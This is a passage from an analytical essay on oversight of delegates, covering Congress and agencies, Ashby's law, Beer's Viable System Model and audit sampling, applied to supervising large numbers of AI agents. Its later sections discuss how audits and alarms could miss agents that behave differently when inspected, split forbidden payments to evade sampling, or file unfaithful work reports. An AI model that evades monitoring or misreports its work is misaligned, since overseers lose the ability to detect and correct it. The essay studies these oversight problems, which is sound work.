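The Supreme Court has not tightened the test since. On 22 June 2026 it declined to hear a case that could have revived the nondelegation doctrine, a challenge to an Environmental Protection Agency programme for phasing down certain refrigerants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026). The justices gave no reasons (Clark, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*, 2026), so the refusal reveals little about their views. *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement* (2026) places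 the term's tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, under a different heading, the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, judges also examine Congress's instructions, presuming that it has not handed over a decision of great political and economic importance unless it clearly said so.

A dispute about horse racing has raised the question of when a government agency must review the decisions of a private body it oversees. Congress authorised a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to propose and enforce rules on doping and racetrack safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue people without asking the FTC first, though the FTC can later reverse a sanction. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that two appeals courts disagreed about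 this arrangement after the *Consumers' Research* ruling. The Fifth Circuit found that review came too late, because penalties take effect at once unless an official suspends them, and people under investigation may settle before any review. The Sixth Circuit upheld the arrangement, partly because the FTC could make a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission. Both sides' requests for Supreme Court review were still pending on 8 September 2026.

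The Fifth Circuit's point about settlements is strong. If people settle whenever a fight would cost more than the fine, the FTC will mostly see cases that someone could afford to contest. It could examine every appeal carefully and still have a misleading picture of how the Authority treats everyone else. The Sixth Circuit relied on something like the standby control of Pettit's herdsman, but the FTC would need to learn about the other cases to know when to step in.

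### Police patrols and fire alarms

Many people outside Congress see what agencies decide. Companies and citizens know how an agency has treated them, and can often comment on a rule before it becomes final. Courts examine decisions that somebody challenges, but they can generally only strike down a bad rule, not write a better one. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* describes each agency's inspector general as its internal audit officer. An inspector general can find a problem but cannot make anyone fix it, as the long series of reports on Veterans Affairs scheduling showed.

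Congressional committees also monitor agencies. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe a lingering misperception that committees are unwilling to do this, and point to studies showing that they spend considerable resources on it. In *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin (2023) similarly found from new data that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

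*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) is the best-known defence of Congress's apparent neglect of oversight. It distinguishes "police patrol" oversight, in which Congress looks for problems on its own initiative, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch agencies on its behalf and raise the alarm. Police patrols include reading documents, commissioning studies, sending people to observe an agency's work and holding hearings. Fire alarms include giving citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to sue. Stafford Beer's model of organisations has an alarm channel with a similar purpose.

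McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer alarms, which are complaints from people affected by an agency's decisions, to patrols, in which Congress looks for problems itself. On patrol, members spend most of their time on decisions that nobody minds and still miss most of the bad ones. With alarms, they hear about the cases their voters care about and can take credit for responding, while other people do much of the watching. A Congress that seems to be neglecting its agencies may therefore have chosen a way to oversee them that takes less effort. Complaints also help when a law's goals are vague, because Congress can work out what it wants by considering a concrete case.

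Suppose that an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, that Congress would want to reverse 100 of them, and that a committee's staff can examine 200. If the staff choose at random, they will find two bad decisions on average. Now suppose that people complain about 60 of the 100 bad decisions and about 2% of the good ones. The staff receive 258 complaints, and by examining 200 of them they find about 47 bad decisions. But if the harm is so hard to notice that only one of the 100 bad decisions draws a complaint, they find only that one and would do better with the random sample.

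The main weakness of fire alarms is that they favour organised interests, because they work best for people who know that an agency has harmed them and have the means to say so. If the FCC cut a subsidy, the schools or carriers that lost money would notice at once, and they have associations to speak for them. Telephone customers pay for the fund through one line on a bill, so few have much reason to investigate it. An organisation did raise the alarm in their case, but it had to be willing to spend years in court.

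Some victims cannot complain, however well organised they are. Patients injured by a dangerous drug that a regulator approved may find out what harmed them, but patients who would have recovered with a good drug that it delayed may never learn that the drug existed. If Congress judges the regulator by complaints, the regulator has a reason to delay drugs too long. Giving more people the right to complain would do little to fix this, because somebody has to study the delayed drugs to discover the harm.

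Someone also has to answer the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that scholars knew much less about why individual legislators choose to intervene than about the procedures that alert them. A member who investigates an agency uses their own time and staff, while the whole legislature shares the benefit, so each member has some reason to leave the work to others.

*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) described a dispute in which each side assumed much of its conclusion. Some scholars equated delegation with abdication because they assumed expert officials would systematically mislead legislators, while others assumed oversight was enough to prevent this. McCubbins and Schwartz showed that few patrols did not mean no oversight, but they did not show that alarms would alert Congress to the harms it most needed to know about.

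### Seeing a decision without being able to reverse it

Congress could once correct an agency quickly, because many statutes contained a "legislative veto" that let one or both houses cancel a decision without passing a new law. In one case, an immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa. The law required the Attorney General to report such suspensions to Congress, with reasons, and allowed either house to cancel them. The House of Representatives cancelled Chadha's. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House could not do this, because congressional action that changes people's legal rights has to pass both houses and go to the President.

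In *Consumers' Research*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh quoted a footnote from *Chadha* that lists the checks that remain: the terms of the original statute, review by the courts, and Congress's power "to modify or revoke the authority entirely". To use that last power, Congress has to pass another law, which the President can veto if he supports the agency. Congress then needs two thirds of each house to override him, so 34 of the 100 senators can protect an agency's decision that everyone else in Congress has read and rejected. Under Premise 2, correcting drift requires seeing decisions, but *Chadha* shows that seeing them is not enough.

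Congress can also cut an agency's budget or call its head to a hearing, and an agency that expects either may give way beforehand. But these penalties leave the decision in force, so they work less well if the agency cares more about the decision than about the penalty.

Kavanaugh suggested another possibility, that independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot dismiss at will, might have to submit their rules to Congress for approval before the rules could take effect. Congress could then block a rule by ignoring it, whereas a proposed charge takes effect if the FCC ignores it for 14 days. An inattentive principal would therefore block all proposals, including good ones, instead of letting them all through.

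Requiring Congress to vote on agency rules would also create a great deal of work. Federal agencies issue thousands of rules a year, while Congress passes at most a few hundred laws. If the agencies covered by the requirement proposed 3,000 rules, both houses would have to vote on many times the number of laws they now pass, even though the 535 members could divide up the reading and have fewer than six rules each. Congress would still not vote on the individual permits, fines and claims to which officials apply those rules.

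## Requisite variety: how much a narrow channel can regulate

Congress would struggle with 3,000 agency rules a year even if its members read every one, because it can respond to only a limited number. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formalized this kind of limit as a theorem, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

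Variety is the number of different possibilities in a set, so a coin toss has a variety of two. A disturbance is anything that could push an outcome away from what someone wants, and a regulator is whoever or whatever responds to it. In a heated room, the weather is the disturbance, the thermostat is the regulator and the temperature is the outcome. A good regulator keeps the variety of the disturbance from reaching the outcome. Ashby remarked that someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn could not tell what the weather was outside.

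### Ashby's table game

Ashby explained the law with a game. One player picks a disturbance. The regulator sees which one it is and picks a response, and a table that both can see gives the outcome. This table has eight disturbances and two responses, X and Y:

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome with X | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
| Outcome with Y | e | f | g | h | a | b | c | d |

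Neither response gives the same outcome for two disturbances, so no letter appears twice in the same row. To get as few different outcomes as possible, the regulator can answer disturbances 1 to 4 with X and 5 to 8 with Y, which leaves a, b, c and d. No table of this kind allows fewer than four, because each letter can cover at most two of the eight disturbances, one in each row. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

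A less convenient table might leave more than four outcomes. Ashby pointed out that no experiment could refute the law, because it concerns the possible arrangements of letters in a table. But anyone who applies it to an army or a group of AI agents still has to show that their case fits the table.

Variety is easier to handle as a logarithm. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so it takes three bits to choose among eight possibilities and one bit to choose between two. Division becomes subtraction, and the minimum is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. If some disturbances are likelier than others, entropy replaces the simple count. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty as the average number of bits needed to identify which possibility has occurred. For a disturbance D, a response R and an outcome E, Ashby proved that

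H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D).

H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who knows the disturbance. The proof assumes a counterpart of the no-repeats rule, that for any fixed response the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. If the disturbance fully determines the response, H(R|D) is zero. If the regulator responds at random, H(R|D) cancels H(R), and she can't make the outcome less uncertain than the disturbance, however many responses she has. Only the part of her response that depends on the disturbance helps, so she has to learn something about the disturbance.

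Ashby therefore treated a regulator as a communication channel. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had shown that a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information the channel can carry. Ashby's disturbance corresponds to the noise, and his regulator to the correction channel. One of his exercises concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers together can send him 576,000 bits a day, and he can dictate 360,000 bits of orders. The enemy's ten million bits are about 17 times what he can take in and 28 times what he can order. More signallers would not help him much, because his orders are the narrower channel. Congress has been in a similar position since *Chadha*, because it can read more decisions than it can reverse.

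### What looking adds to a fixed policy

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), put a limit on what a controller can gain by observing the system it controls. They compared a controller that acts without looking with one that observes the system first. Their bound is:

reduction in uncertainty with observation ≤ best reduction without observation + information gathered.

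Limits that a principal sets in advance are a policy that stays the same whatever her agents do. Seeing their decisions gives her information she could use to adjust that policy.

Suppose an agent's decisions are equally likely to be right or wrong, and the principal can only let each one stand or reverse it. Half end up wrong whether she lets them all stand or reverses them all. If she sees whether each decision is right, she gains one bit per decision and can make them all right. If she relies on a report that is wrong one time in ten, she gains 0.53 bits per decision, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and a tenth of the decisions end up wrong. The arithmetic comes from Touchette and Lloyd's example of a controller that can leave a bit alone or flip it.

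A fixed policy achieves nothing here because neither response makes different decisions lead to the same outcome, but other responses can. If the research group leader's calendar accepts every student automatically, the outcome is the same whether or not her agent would have refused, so she does not need to check its decision. The cap on the division manager's budget has this effect only on figures above £800,000, all of which it reduces to £800,000. Ashby compared a tortoise, whose shell reduces many different blows to nothing, with a fencer without armour, who has to watch his opponent closely.

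One bit of observation can sometimes improve on the best fixed policy by more than one bit. Touchette and Lloyd explain why in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). The one-bit limit is measured from the most that a fixed action could achieve for any mix of cases, which may be more than it achieves for the mix the controller actually faces.

Suppose a machine can fail in four equally likely ways. Repair kit A fixes faults 1 and 2, and kit B fixes faults 3 and 4. An owner who always uses kit A fixes half her machines, so the uncertainty about a machine's condition falls from 2 bits to 1.5. If she also receives one bit of information per machine, telling her which pair the fault belongs to, she can fix every machine and the uncertainty falls to zero. One bit of observation can therefore improve on the best blind policy by 1.5 bits, provided that the principal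 has good procedures ready and only needs to know which to use.

The bound concerns uncertainty, not quality. A principal who reversed every right decision and let every wrong one stand would leave no uncertainty, because every final decision would be wrong. Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting entropy as a prerequisite for control, not the whole of it. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the analysis to a broader class of costs. The bound also covers only a single step, and *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for several steps "very weak". Adding up the bits in a year's reports therefore would not show how far a principal could have corrected her agents.

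### Whether the law rules out human control of many AI agents

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) states Ashby's law in a strong form, in which complete control requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as the system it regulates. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reports a view among practitioners that human review collapses at the speed and scale of AI agents. Together, these suggest an argument that human control is impossible. The person in the earlier example can read 200 of the five million decisions that her 10,000 agents make each day. If each decision could go either of two ways, independently of the rest, the decisions would have five million bits of variety. She supplies at most 200 bits by approving or reversing 200 of them, so by Ashby's law at least 4,999,800 bits remain.

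The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion follows only if she is the sole regulator, every difference among the decisions matters to her goal, and nobody can reduce the variety at its source.

Ashby once wrote as though a ruler regulated alone, calculating that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he added that this would have to be tested in the future. The figure may be a fair measure of what Hitler could regulate in person, but it leaves out the officials who regulated on his behalf. In the next part of the book, Ashby described a controller who only chooses the target and leaves the disturbances to an obedient regulator. If the regulator can achieve whatever target she chooses, the controller has complete control of the outcome without learning anything about the disturbances. She only has to send one bit to choose between two targets.

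This is the best formal case for governing by intent alone, but it assumes a perfect regulator. An agent that misreads the target or prefers a different one introduces errors that the principal has to correct through her own channel, so the law applies again to her, with those errors as the disturbances. The practitioners cited in *The CASE Framework* want machines to absorb the variety while people set boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences. That division of work is sensible, but someone still has to detect when the machines are absorbing the variety badly.

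Not every difference among decisions matters, either. If outcomes a, b, c and d would all suit the regulator in the game, two responses are enough for complete success against the eight disturbances. The strong form of the law applies only if a single outcome will do and nothing else absorbs the disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* includes a term for buffering, which reduces variety without any active response, as when a thick wall keeps out changes in the weather. Ashby made a similar allowance for tables with repeated outcomes. If each response gave the same outcome for four of the eight disturbances, the minimum would be 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 bits, or a single outcome.

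Most of the differences among the five million decisions, such as the wording of a refusal, probably wouldn't matter to any principal. But the calculation takes the research group leader's goal as given, and Ashby assumed throughout his book that outside considerations had already settled which outcomes were acceptable. She had not listed students among her priorities. A calculation based on her instructions would have counted refusing a student and refusing a salesman as the same outcome, and might have shown her to be in full control.

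*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a regulator can hold a legal condition steady only if someone makes it measurable, can observe it, and connects the observations to a decision rule and an intervention. It also argues that a single audit is the wrong kind of tool if it is the only oversight of agents that keep producing new behaviour. The paper describes this as an application of Ashby's law and "not an information-theoretic proof", and the law can support little more than that.

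The figure of five million bits also holds only if the decisions vary independently. Ashby thought that a regulator that could neither increase its capacity nor lower its standards could only hope to find that the disturbances varied less than they seemed to. The decisions of AI agents may well meet this condition. If all 10,000 agents run on the same model and misread an instruction in the same way, sharing the error makes it dangerous, but once somebody notices it, one change to the instruction might correct it everywhere.

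A principal can also reduce variety by restricting what the agents can do or by slowing them down. Slowing them down matters because, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out, a regulator may have enough different responses but be unable to use them quickly enough to keep up. Both remedies make the agents less useful to her.

The argument so far shows only that Ashby's law does not rule out people controlling large numbers of AI agents, not that they do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* distinguishes intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. A principal who is entitled to stop, correct or replace any of 10,000 agents has high intrinsic variety, but almost no effective variety if she cannot tell which agents need intervention. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal from real authority in much the same way.

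### Attenuation and amplification

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who applied Ashby's law to organisations, described two ways to match a complicated operation to a manager with limited capacity. Attenuation reduces the variety that reaches her, and amplification extends the reach of her responses.

Summaries, samples, categories and thresholds all reduce the information that reaches a manager. If a report sorts eight equally likely kinds of case into green and red, four of each, three bits go in and one comes out. The report gives even a clever manager no basis for treating two red cases differently. Which distinctions she loses depends on who chose the categories. Wells Fargo's figure for "slippage", for example, did not distinguish empty accounts that had been opened honestly from those opened dishonestly.

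Governing by results is also a form of attenuation. Ashby called a regulator that acts only on outcomes "error-controlled" and showed that it cannot be perfect. A thermostat in a water bath responds to a cold draught only after the water has begun to cool, and the steadier it keeps the temperature, the less one can learn about the draughts from the temperature. The thermostat works because small errors come before large ones. A principal who relies on results likewise has to accept small failures to get information, and she gets no warning if the first failure is a large one, as it could have been for Apollo.

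The principal loses less if she can choose her own questions. Ashby imagined searching the visible universe for one particular atom. Testing atoms one at a time, at a million a second, would take a number of centuries too long to write across his page. If he could instead ask which half of the universe held the atom, then which half of that half, and so on at one question a second, he would find it in just over four minutes. With twenty-three such answers, the principal could find one bad decision among five million. But some person or program would have to tell reliably whether a batch of 2.5 million contained it, and she would have to know what makes a decision bad.

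Ashby's examples of amplification are mostly machines. Suppose a water bath needs heating or cooling 100 times a day, or 36,500 one-bit corrections a year. If its owner can build a thermostat by making choices worth 1,000 bits, the thermostat makes all the corrections, and over a year he has amplified his choices about 36 times. In another example, twenty men cannot adjust the air in 2,000 rooms by hand, but they may be able to keep 2,000 air-conditioners working. A principal who sends one new instruction to 10,000 AI agents amplifies her response in a similar way.

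The extra variety has to come from another source, which Ashby called supplementation. He compared it to a crane, whose driver moves a lever while coal or oil supplies the power. Each air-conditioner senses the temperature of its own room, which the mechanics never learn, so they influence what it does on a particular day only through how they built or repaired it. Amplification also spreads mistakes. If a principal tells 10,000 agents to protect her colleagues' calendars, they may all start refusing students' meeting requests.

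Ashby advised people who use such an amplifier to forget where the extra capacity comes from and think of themselves as workmen with power tools. That is reasonable for someone using a thermostat, which has no aims of its own and whose failures show up on a thermometer, but it is poor advice for a principal whose agents may drift, because the agents supply the extra capacity and are what she most needs to check.

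### How finely a principal can correct her agents

Amplification can have several levels. Ashby suggested that a doctor who kept the mechanics healthy could claim to be regulating the 2,000 rooms too. Congress, an agency and the agency's officials form a similar chain, and so would a person, a few supervising programs and 10,000 AI agents. At each level, delegates can regulate far more on the principal's behalf than she could alone. But she can correct those delegates in no more ways than there are situations she can tell apart from the information she receives about them.

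Suppose she learns about her agents only through a daily signal that is green, amber or red. Whatever her powers, she can then respond to what they have done in at most three ways. If the agents can drift in twelve ways, and no response gives the same result for any two of them, at least four different results remain. She can escape this limit, for example by stopping all the agents, which gives the same result for every kind of drift but also stops their useful work. It is better to treat red as a reason to read some of the decisions, because reading them gives her information that the colour does not, though she has no reason to start reading when the signal is wrongly green.

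## Occasional audits and alarm signals in Beer's Viable System Model

A principal who reads decisions only when an alarm goes off never checks the alarm itself. Stafford Beer's Viable System Model, which sets out what he thought any organisation needs to survive, gives managers an alarm but also has them inspect the work at times they choose. These correspond to the alarms and audits in premise 4. According to premise 4, neither keeps pace as agents multiply and speed up.

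Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, argues that every such organisation has five subsystems:

- System One consists of the units that do the organisation's work, such as factories or schools, each with its own managers.
- System Two keeps the units from disrupting one another, as a timetable keeps two classes out of the same room.
- System Three has an overall view of current operations and allocates resources among the units.
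- System Four studies the outside world and plans for the future.
- System Five decides what the organisation is for, and balances current operations against plans for the future.

Each unit in System One has all five systems of its own, so a company, its divisions and their factories all have the same structure.

### Inspecting the work itself

System Three gets its information about a unit mainly from the unit's own managers, and Beer had seen how figures can change as they are passed up to senior management. In *The Falcondale Collection*, a workshop transcript, he describes having a drink with a company chairman who asked his financial director what the next balance sheet would say. The director replied, "What do you want it to say Chairman?"

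The model gives System Three another channel, which Beer called System Three Star, that runs to the work itself rather than to the unit's managers. Beer's 1985 workbook, *Diagnosing the System for Organizations*, defines it as sporadic, "high-variety" intervention in actual operations, and gives audit as the typical case. High variety means it picks up far more detail than a routine report does. As cloudstreet-dev's *The Viable System Model* explains, it bypasses the normal reporting chain, so System Three can compare what a unit reports with what it does.

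Beer's workshop discussed safety as an example. Safety laws reach the units as commands. System Two makes sure that all units follow the same safety practices, so that nobody walks without a hard hat into a unit where rocks fall. System Three Star handles safety checks. A unit can report no accidents this month even if nobody there wears a hard hat, but an inspector would notice the missing hats within minutes.

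A company can have an audit department and still not audit the work itself. In Beer's terms, Wells Fargo's auditors examined only the managers' arrangements.

### An alarm that climbs

Beer's *Brain of the Firm* (second edition, 1981) describes an alarm he called "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. For example, if a factory's output starts to fall in a way that chance cannot explain, a computer alerts only the factory's managers, who have agreed beforehand how long they should need to fix such a problem. Their superiors hear of it only if the managers don't fix it in that time. The alert then automatically goes up one level, where the same process repeats.

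In the version Beer designed for Chile, an alarm could pass from a factory to its enterprise, then to the industrial sector, the branch of industry and finally the minister. If the factory had three days to fix the problem and each level above it had two, the minister would hear of it on the ninth day. Beer thought that would be a disgrace, because managers at four levels would have failed.

The managers do not choose whether to report the problem. Beer wanted to cover those who were too sure of themselves, too lazy or too corrupt to ask for help. His alarm differs from the complaints that alert Congress, which somebody has to decide to make, and from reports that depend on the agent's judgement. But it can respond only to what somebody measures, and superiors learn from it that something is wrong but not why. The advantage of not identifying causes is that an unforeseen one can still set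 off the alarm, as long as it affects a measured figure. *The science of the unknowable* finds a similar attitude in all of Beer's work, which its abstract describes as the view that the world can always surprise us and that nobody can dominate it through knowledge.

Beer also designed a hand-operated alarm, a dial that people could turn anywhere between total satisfaction and total disquiet. Citizens watching a political broadcast would each set a dial, and a meter in the studio would show everyone the combined result. In a trial with ten dials and about fifteen people, all friends from the project, a lecturer tried to follow the meter as he spoke. The audience soon learned to rig it and plotted to confuse him by alternating approval with disapproval. The trial was small, but it shows how easily people can manipulate an alarm they control.

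### Why autonomy needs both

Beer accepted Ashby's law and concluded that central managers could not deal with every situation their units face, so the units have to settle most things themselves. But he thought autonomy was always relative. People breathe without thinking about it, but someone running for a bus overrides the normal rhythm of their breathing for a good reason. At the workshop, Beer said that managers should likewise restrict a unit as far as the identity of the whole organisation requires, and no further.

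To follow that rule, managers have to know when a unit's trouble threatens the whole organization. If they have an alarm they trust to signal this, they can leave the unit alone while the alarm is silent. Otherwise, they must keep asking or hope nothing is wrong.

The case for audits rests on what Beer called the first axiom of management, which states that the variety generated by the operating units equals the variety that six "vertical" channels absorb. Two of these channels carry commands. The other four are System Two, which coordinates the units; System Three Star, which audits them; the links through which one unit's work feeds another's; and the connections between the units' environments. The more variety coordination and audits absorb, the less managers have to absorb by giving orders. A director with no way to check a division's reports is likely to demand more approvals and write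 more rules, but being able to send someone to look from time to time lets her leave the division to its work.

This is a plausible account of why managers interfere, but the axiom is less precise than it sounds. Beer judged variety by eye rather than counting it. He could see that three men without computers would never be able to plan the production of a whole steelworks. But a director cannot use his equation to decide between two audits a year and two hundred.

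### Alarms in Chile, 1971–73

In November 1971, Beer spent ten days in Chile at the invitation of officials in Salvador Allende's socialist government, which was taking over much of the country's industry. He drew up a plan, Project Cybersyn, to collect figures from factories every day and warn managers of trouble. He estimated that governments in advanced countries typically waited about nine months for a full picture of their economies.

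Teams of operational researchers visited the factories and chose ten or a dozen measures for each, such as stocks of raw materials, possible bottlenecks and absenteeism, which Beer regarded as a rough sign of morale. For each measure, they agreed with the factory on what it could achieve now and what it could achieve without its present constraints. Suppose a mill produces 80 tonnes a day, could produce 100 with its existing equipment, and could produce 125 with investment. Its productivity is 80/100, or 0.8. Its "latency" is 100/125, also 0.8. Multiplying the two gives its overall performance, 0.64.

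Factories sent their figures by telex to Santiago, where a computer program checked them for signs of change. The program used a new statistical method to distinguish between a single bad day, a lasting drop and the start of a decline. It became more sensitive whenever it detected a possible change. Most figures stayed within their normal range and the program ignored them, so managers had to read only the warnings.

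Beer reports that the telex network was ready within the planned four months and that a temporary version of the program was working in March 1972. By July it was routinely processing 30 measures. The permanent version produced its first printout that November. He also writes that by late 1972 the system covered about 400 enterprises and some 70% of the nationalised economy. But 400 enterprises with ten measures each would have sent 4,000 figures a day. In May, adjusting the program to eight measures had taken a week, though programmers later found a faster way. The figure of 400 probably reflects the reach of the telex network more than the number of working alarms.

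The project's best-known product, a hexagonal control room with screens on its walls, was in "experimental working order" in January 1973. Staff updated the alarm screens by hand because the project could not afford the equipment to connect them. In September the armed forces overthrew the government.

Within about a year, Cybersyn's small team was using outdated equipment to collect daily figures from much of Chile's industry and had started filtering them by computer. This is evidence that the volume of reports need not overwhelm those at the top. It does not show that the alarms reached the right people in time, or that industry ran better because of them. Beer helped run the project, so his account is not independent, and Chile's economy was in such trouble that the project's effect would be hard to isolate.

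The alarms also depended on the factories' own reports of their outcomes. If a cement works had sold part of its output on the black market and reported normal production, the program would have raised no alarm. Someone would have had to visit the works and count the sacks to discover the missing cement.

### Criticisms of the model

A system that warns factories about their own problems can also let a government watch them. Beer admitted that the automatic alarms "could become oppressive". His main safeguard was that each level directly received only its own figures, and saw a lower level's problem only when the agreed time ran out. A factory could also add measures of its own without telling anyone what they stood for.

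These safeguards depended on people keeping to them. Chile could not afford a computer for every factory, so all the figures went to Santiago. Beer meant the program to discard them after analysis, but he records that the team arranged to store them "for the time being" to compare them with the government's plan. He also concedes that the researchers did not always seek the workers' agreement in the spirit he intended. A later government could have dropped the agreements and used the same telex lines to supervise every factory from the capital.

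The model's vagueness makes this danger harder to judge. Beer wrote in his workbook that the model has no correct interpretation, only more and less useful ones, though some could be wrong, most often those of System Two and System Three Star. He called System Three Star sporadic, but cloudstreet-dev counts real-time data feeds as part of it. A company that audits each branch twice a year and one that records every keystroke could therefore both claim to follow the model, although they give their staff very different amounts of freedom.

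The evidence for the model is also thin. Beer lists applications ranging from a bakery to national governments, and mentions a biologist who found the model fitted honeybee colonies. But he says nobody kept a systematic archive, and he does not claim that his consulting work always succeeded. The claim that all five systems are necessary is hard to test, because if an organisation survives without one of them, Beer can reply that it may not survive much longer. A better test would follow similar organisations with and without independent audits for several years and compare how often the two groups went wrong.

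### How many decisions auditors must read

The arithmetic of sampling tests premise 4 more directly. Suppose that agents make 1,000,000 decisions a day, 100 of which violate some rule, and that reviewers read 2,000 chosen at random. Each decision they read has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a violation, so their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9999^2,000, or about 18%. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read about 30,000 decisions.

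Now suppose that there are ten times as many agents, making ten million decisions and 1,000 violations a day. Reading 2,000 decisions still gives an 18% chance. The number needed for a 95% chance barely changes, from roughly 29,500 to 29,900. It depends almost entirely on how common violations are:

| Violations among all decisions | Decisions to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
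| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

The figures in the table apply when reviewers read only a small share of the decisions and recognise every violation they read. If they miss half of the violations they read, they have to read twice as many decisions to get the same result.

Growth in the number of agents alone therefore does not make sampling ineffective, and premise 4 is too broad. If violations continue at the same rate, reviewers who read 2,000 decisions a day will reach 30,000 in 15 days, whether the agents make a million decisions a day or ten million. But more agents commit more violations during those 15 days, with 1,500 at a million decisions a day and 15,000 at ten million.

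The reviewers will also have found only about three of the violations. That may be enough to correct the policy if the violations share a cause, such as a badly worded instruction, which the principal can then fix for all the agents at once. But a random audit leaves the other violations uncorrected and does not help the people they have already harmed.

Random audits are worst at catching rare, grave acts. If one of the day's million decisions destroys a hospital's records, 2,000 random readings have a 0.2% chance of including it, and reviewers would need to read 950,000 for a 95% chance. Even then, they might find it too late to recover the records. It makes more sense to pick out the dangerous kinds of decision in advance, though this works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. If only 500 of the million decisions involve deleting records, reviewers can examine all 500 before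 they take effect and still have time to read 1,500 others at random.

Sampling can also fail because agents behave differently under inspection, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory and the Chinese factory workers did in front of their managers. If agents recognise nine inspections out of ten and follow the rule whenever they do, violations will make up only 1 in 100,000 of the decisions that reviewers read, and reviewers will need to read 300,000 decisions instead of 30,000. Choosing the sample after the agents have acted avoids this problem, provided that the reviewers have a record that the agents could not alter.

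Some harm is visible only across many decisions. An agent might split one forbidden payment into 100 smaller ones, each of which the rules allow. A random sample of 2,000 from the day's million decisions would have less than a 2% chance of including two or more of these payments, and a reviewer would still have to notice that they belonged together. Reviewers would do better to choose a few agents or customers at random and read everything about them. Even that would not have been enough for the research group leader, who needed to sort her AI agent's refusals by who was asking.

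Speed is a problem for alarms as well as audits. Cybersyn collected its figures once a day and gave managers time to respond, which suited cement plants. If 10,000 AI agents make five million decisions a day, they make about 35,000 in the ten minutes it might take a person to read an alert and decide what to do. The principal can have the alarm stop the agents automatically until somebody responds, but then every false alarm stops useful work.

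An alarm can catch rare acts that a random sample would miss, and audits can look for what the alarm misses. But the better the alarm is, the more decisions reviewers have to read to find a miss. If it catches 90 of the 100 daily violations, the other ten are 1 in 100,000 decisions, and reviewers need to read 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Planting some violations and checking whether the alarm goes off takes less work, though reviewers learn little about how well it catches violations unlike the ones planted.

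## Management by exception: relying on subordinates to report

Many principals have no alarm like Beer's and do little auditing. They expect subordinates to tell them when something is out of the ordinary. The American engineer Frederick Taylor called this the exception principle in *Shop Management* (1903). His ideal manager read only short reports comparing results with past averages or set standards. An assistant first marked the especially good and especially bad exceptions, leaving the manager free to think about policy and judge the people under him.

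Managers now call the practice management by exception. Unlike in an audit, someone else chooses which decisions the principal sees, and she assumes that anything she does not hear about is normal. Taylor's assistant at least worked from figures on every part of the business. Often, though, the person who did the work also decides whether anything in it counts as an exception.

The psychologist Bernard Bass distinguished active management by exception, in which the leader watches for mistakes and departures from standards, from the passive form, in which she waits for problems to reach her. In a 2004 review of leadership research, Timothy Judge and Ronald Piccolo found that neither form was consistently related to outcomes such as followers' satisfaction and the leader's effectiveness. On the whole, active leaders did slightly better and passive ones worse. Much of this evidence comes from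 questionnaires in which followers describe their own leader, so people who dislike their boss may rate her poorly on everything. It also provides little information about whether either kind of leader discovers drift.

### Five things that have to go right

A principal can correct a departure she has not looked for only if five conditions hold, and any of them can fail. A standard must exist, and the subordinate must notice the departure, recognise it as one and be willing to report it. The principal must then have time to respond.

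Sometimes a subordinate has no standard against which to report a departure. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 27% of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and 44% of the misreadings involved a gap in the instructions. In one case, a developer who wanted pages to click through asked for pagination, but the agent built a list that kept loading as the user scrolled. Because the request was unclear, the agent had no departure to report. The study could count only the misreadings that developers noticed and complained about.

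An agent with a clear task may also fail to notice that the task is unfinished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to add a drop-down list of domains to a web page. It changed one form and reported that all the changes were in place, but other controls on the same page still used text boxes.

At Spicheren, Kameke noticed the French troops but did not realise how many there were, so he saw no reason to wait for new orders. The workers in the Chinese phone factory knew that their faster methods departed from the standard ones but were unwilling to report them. A manager following Taylor's principle would have wanted to hear about those exceptions too.

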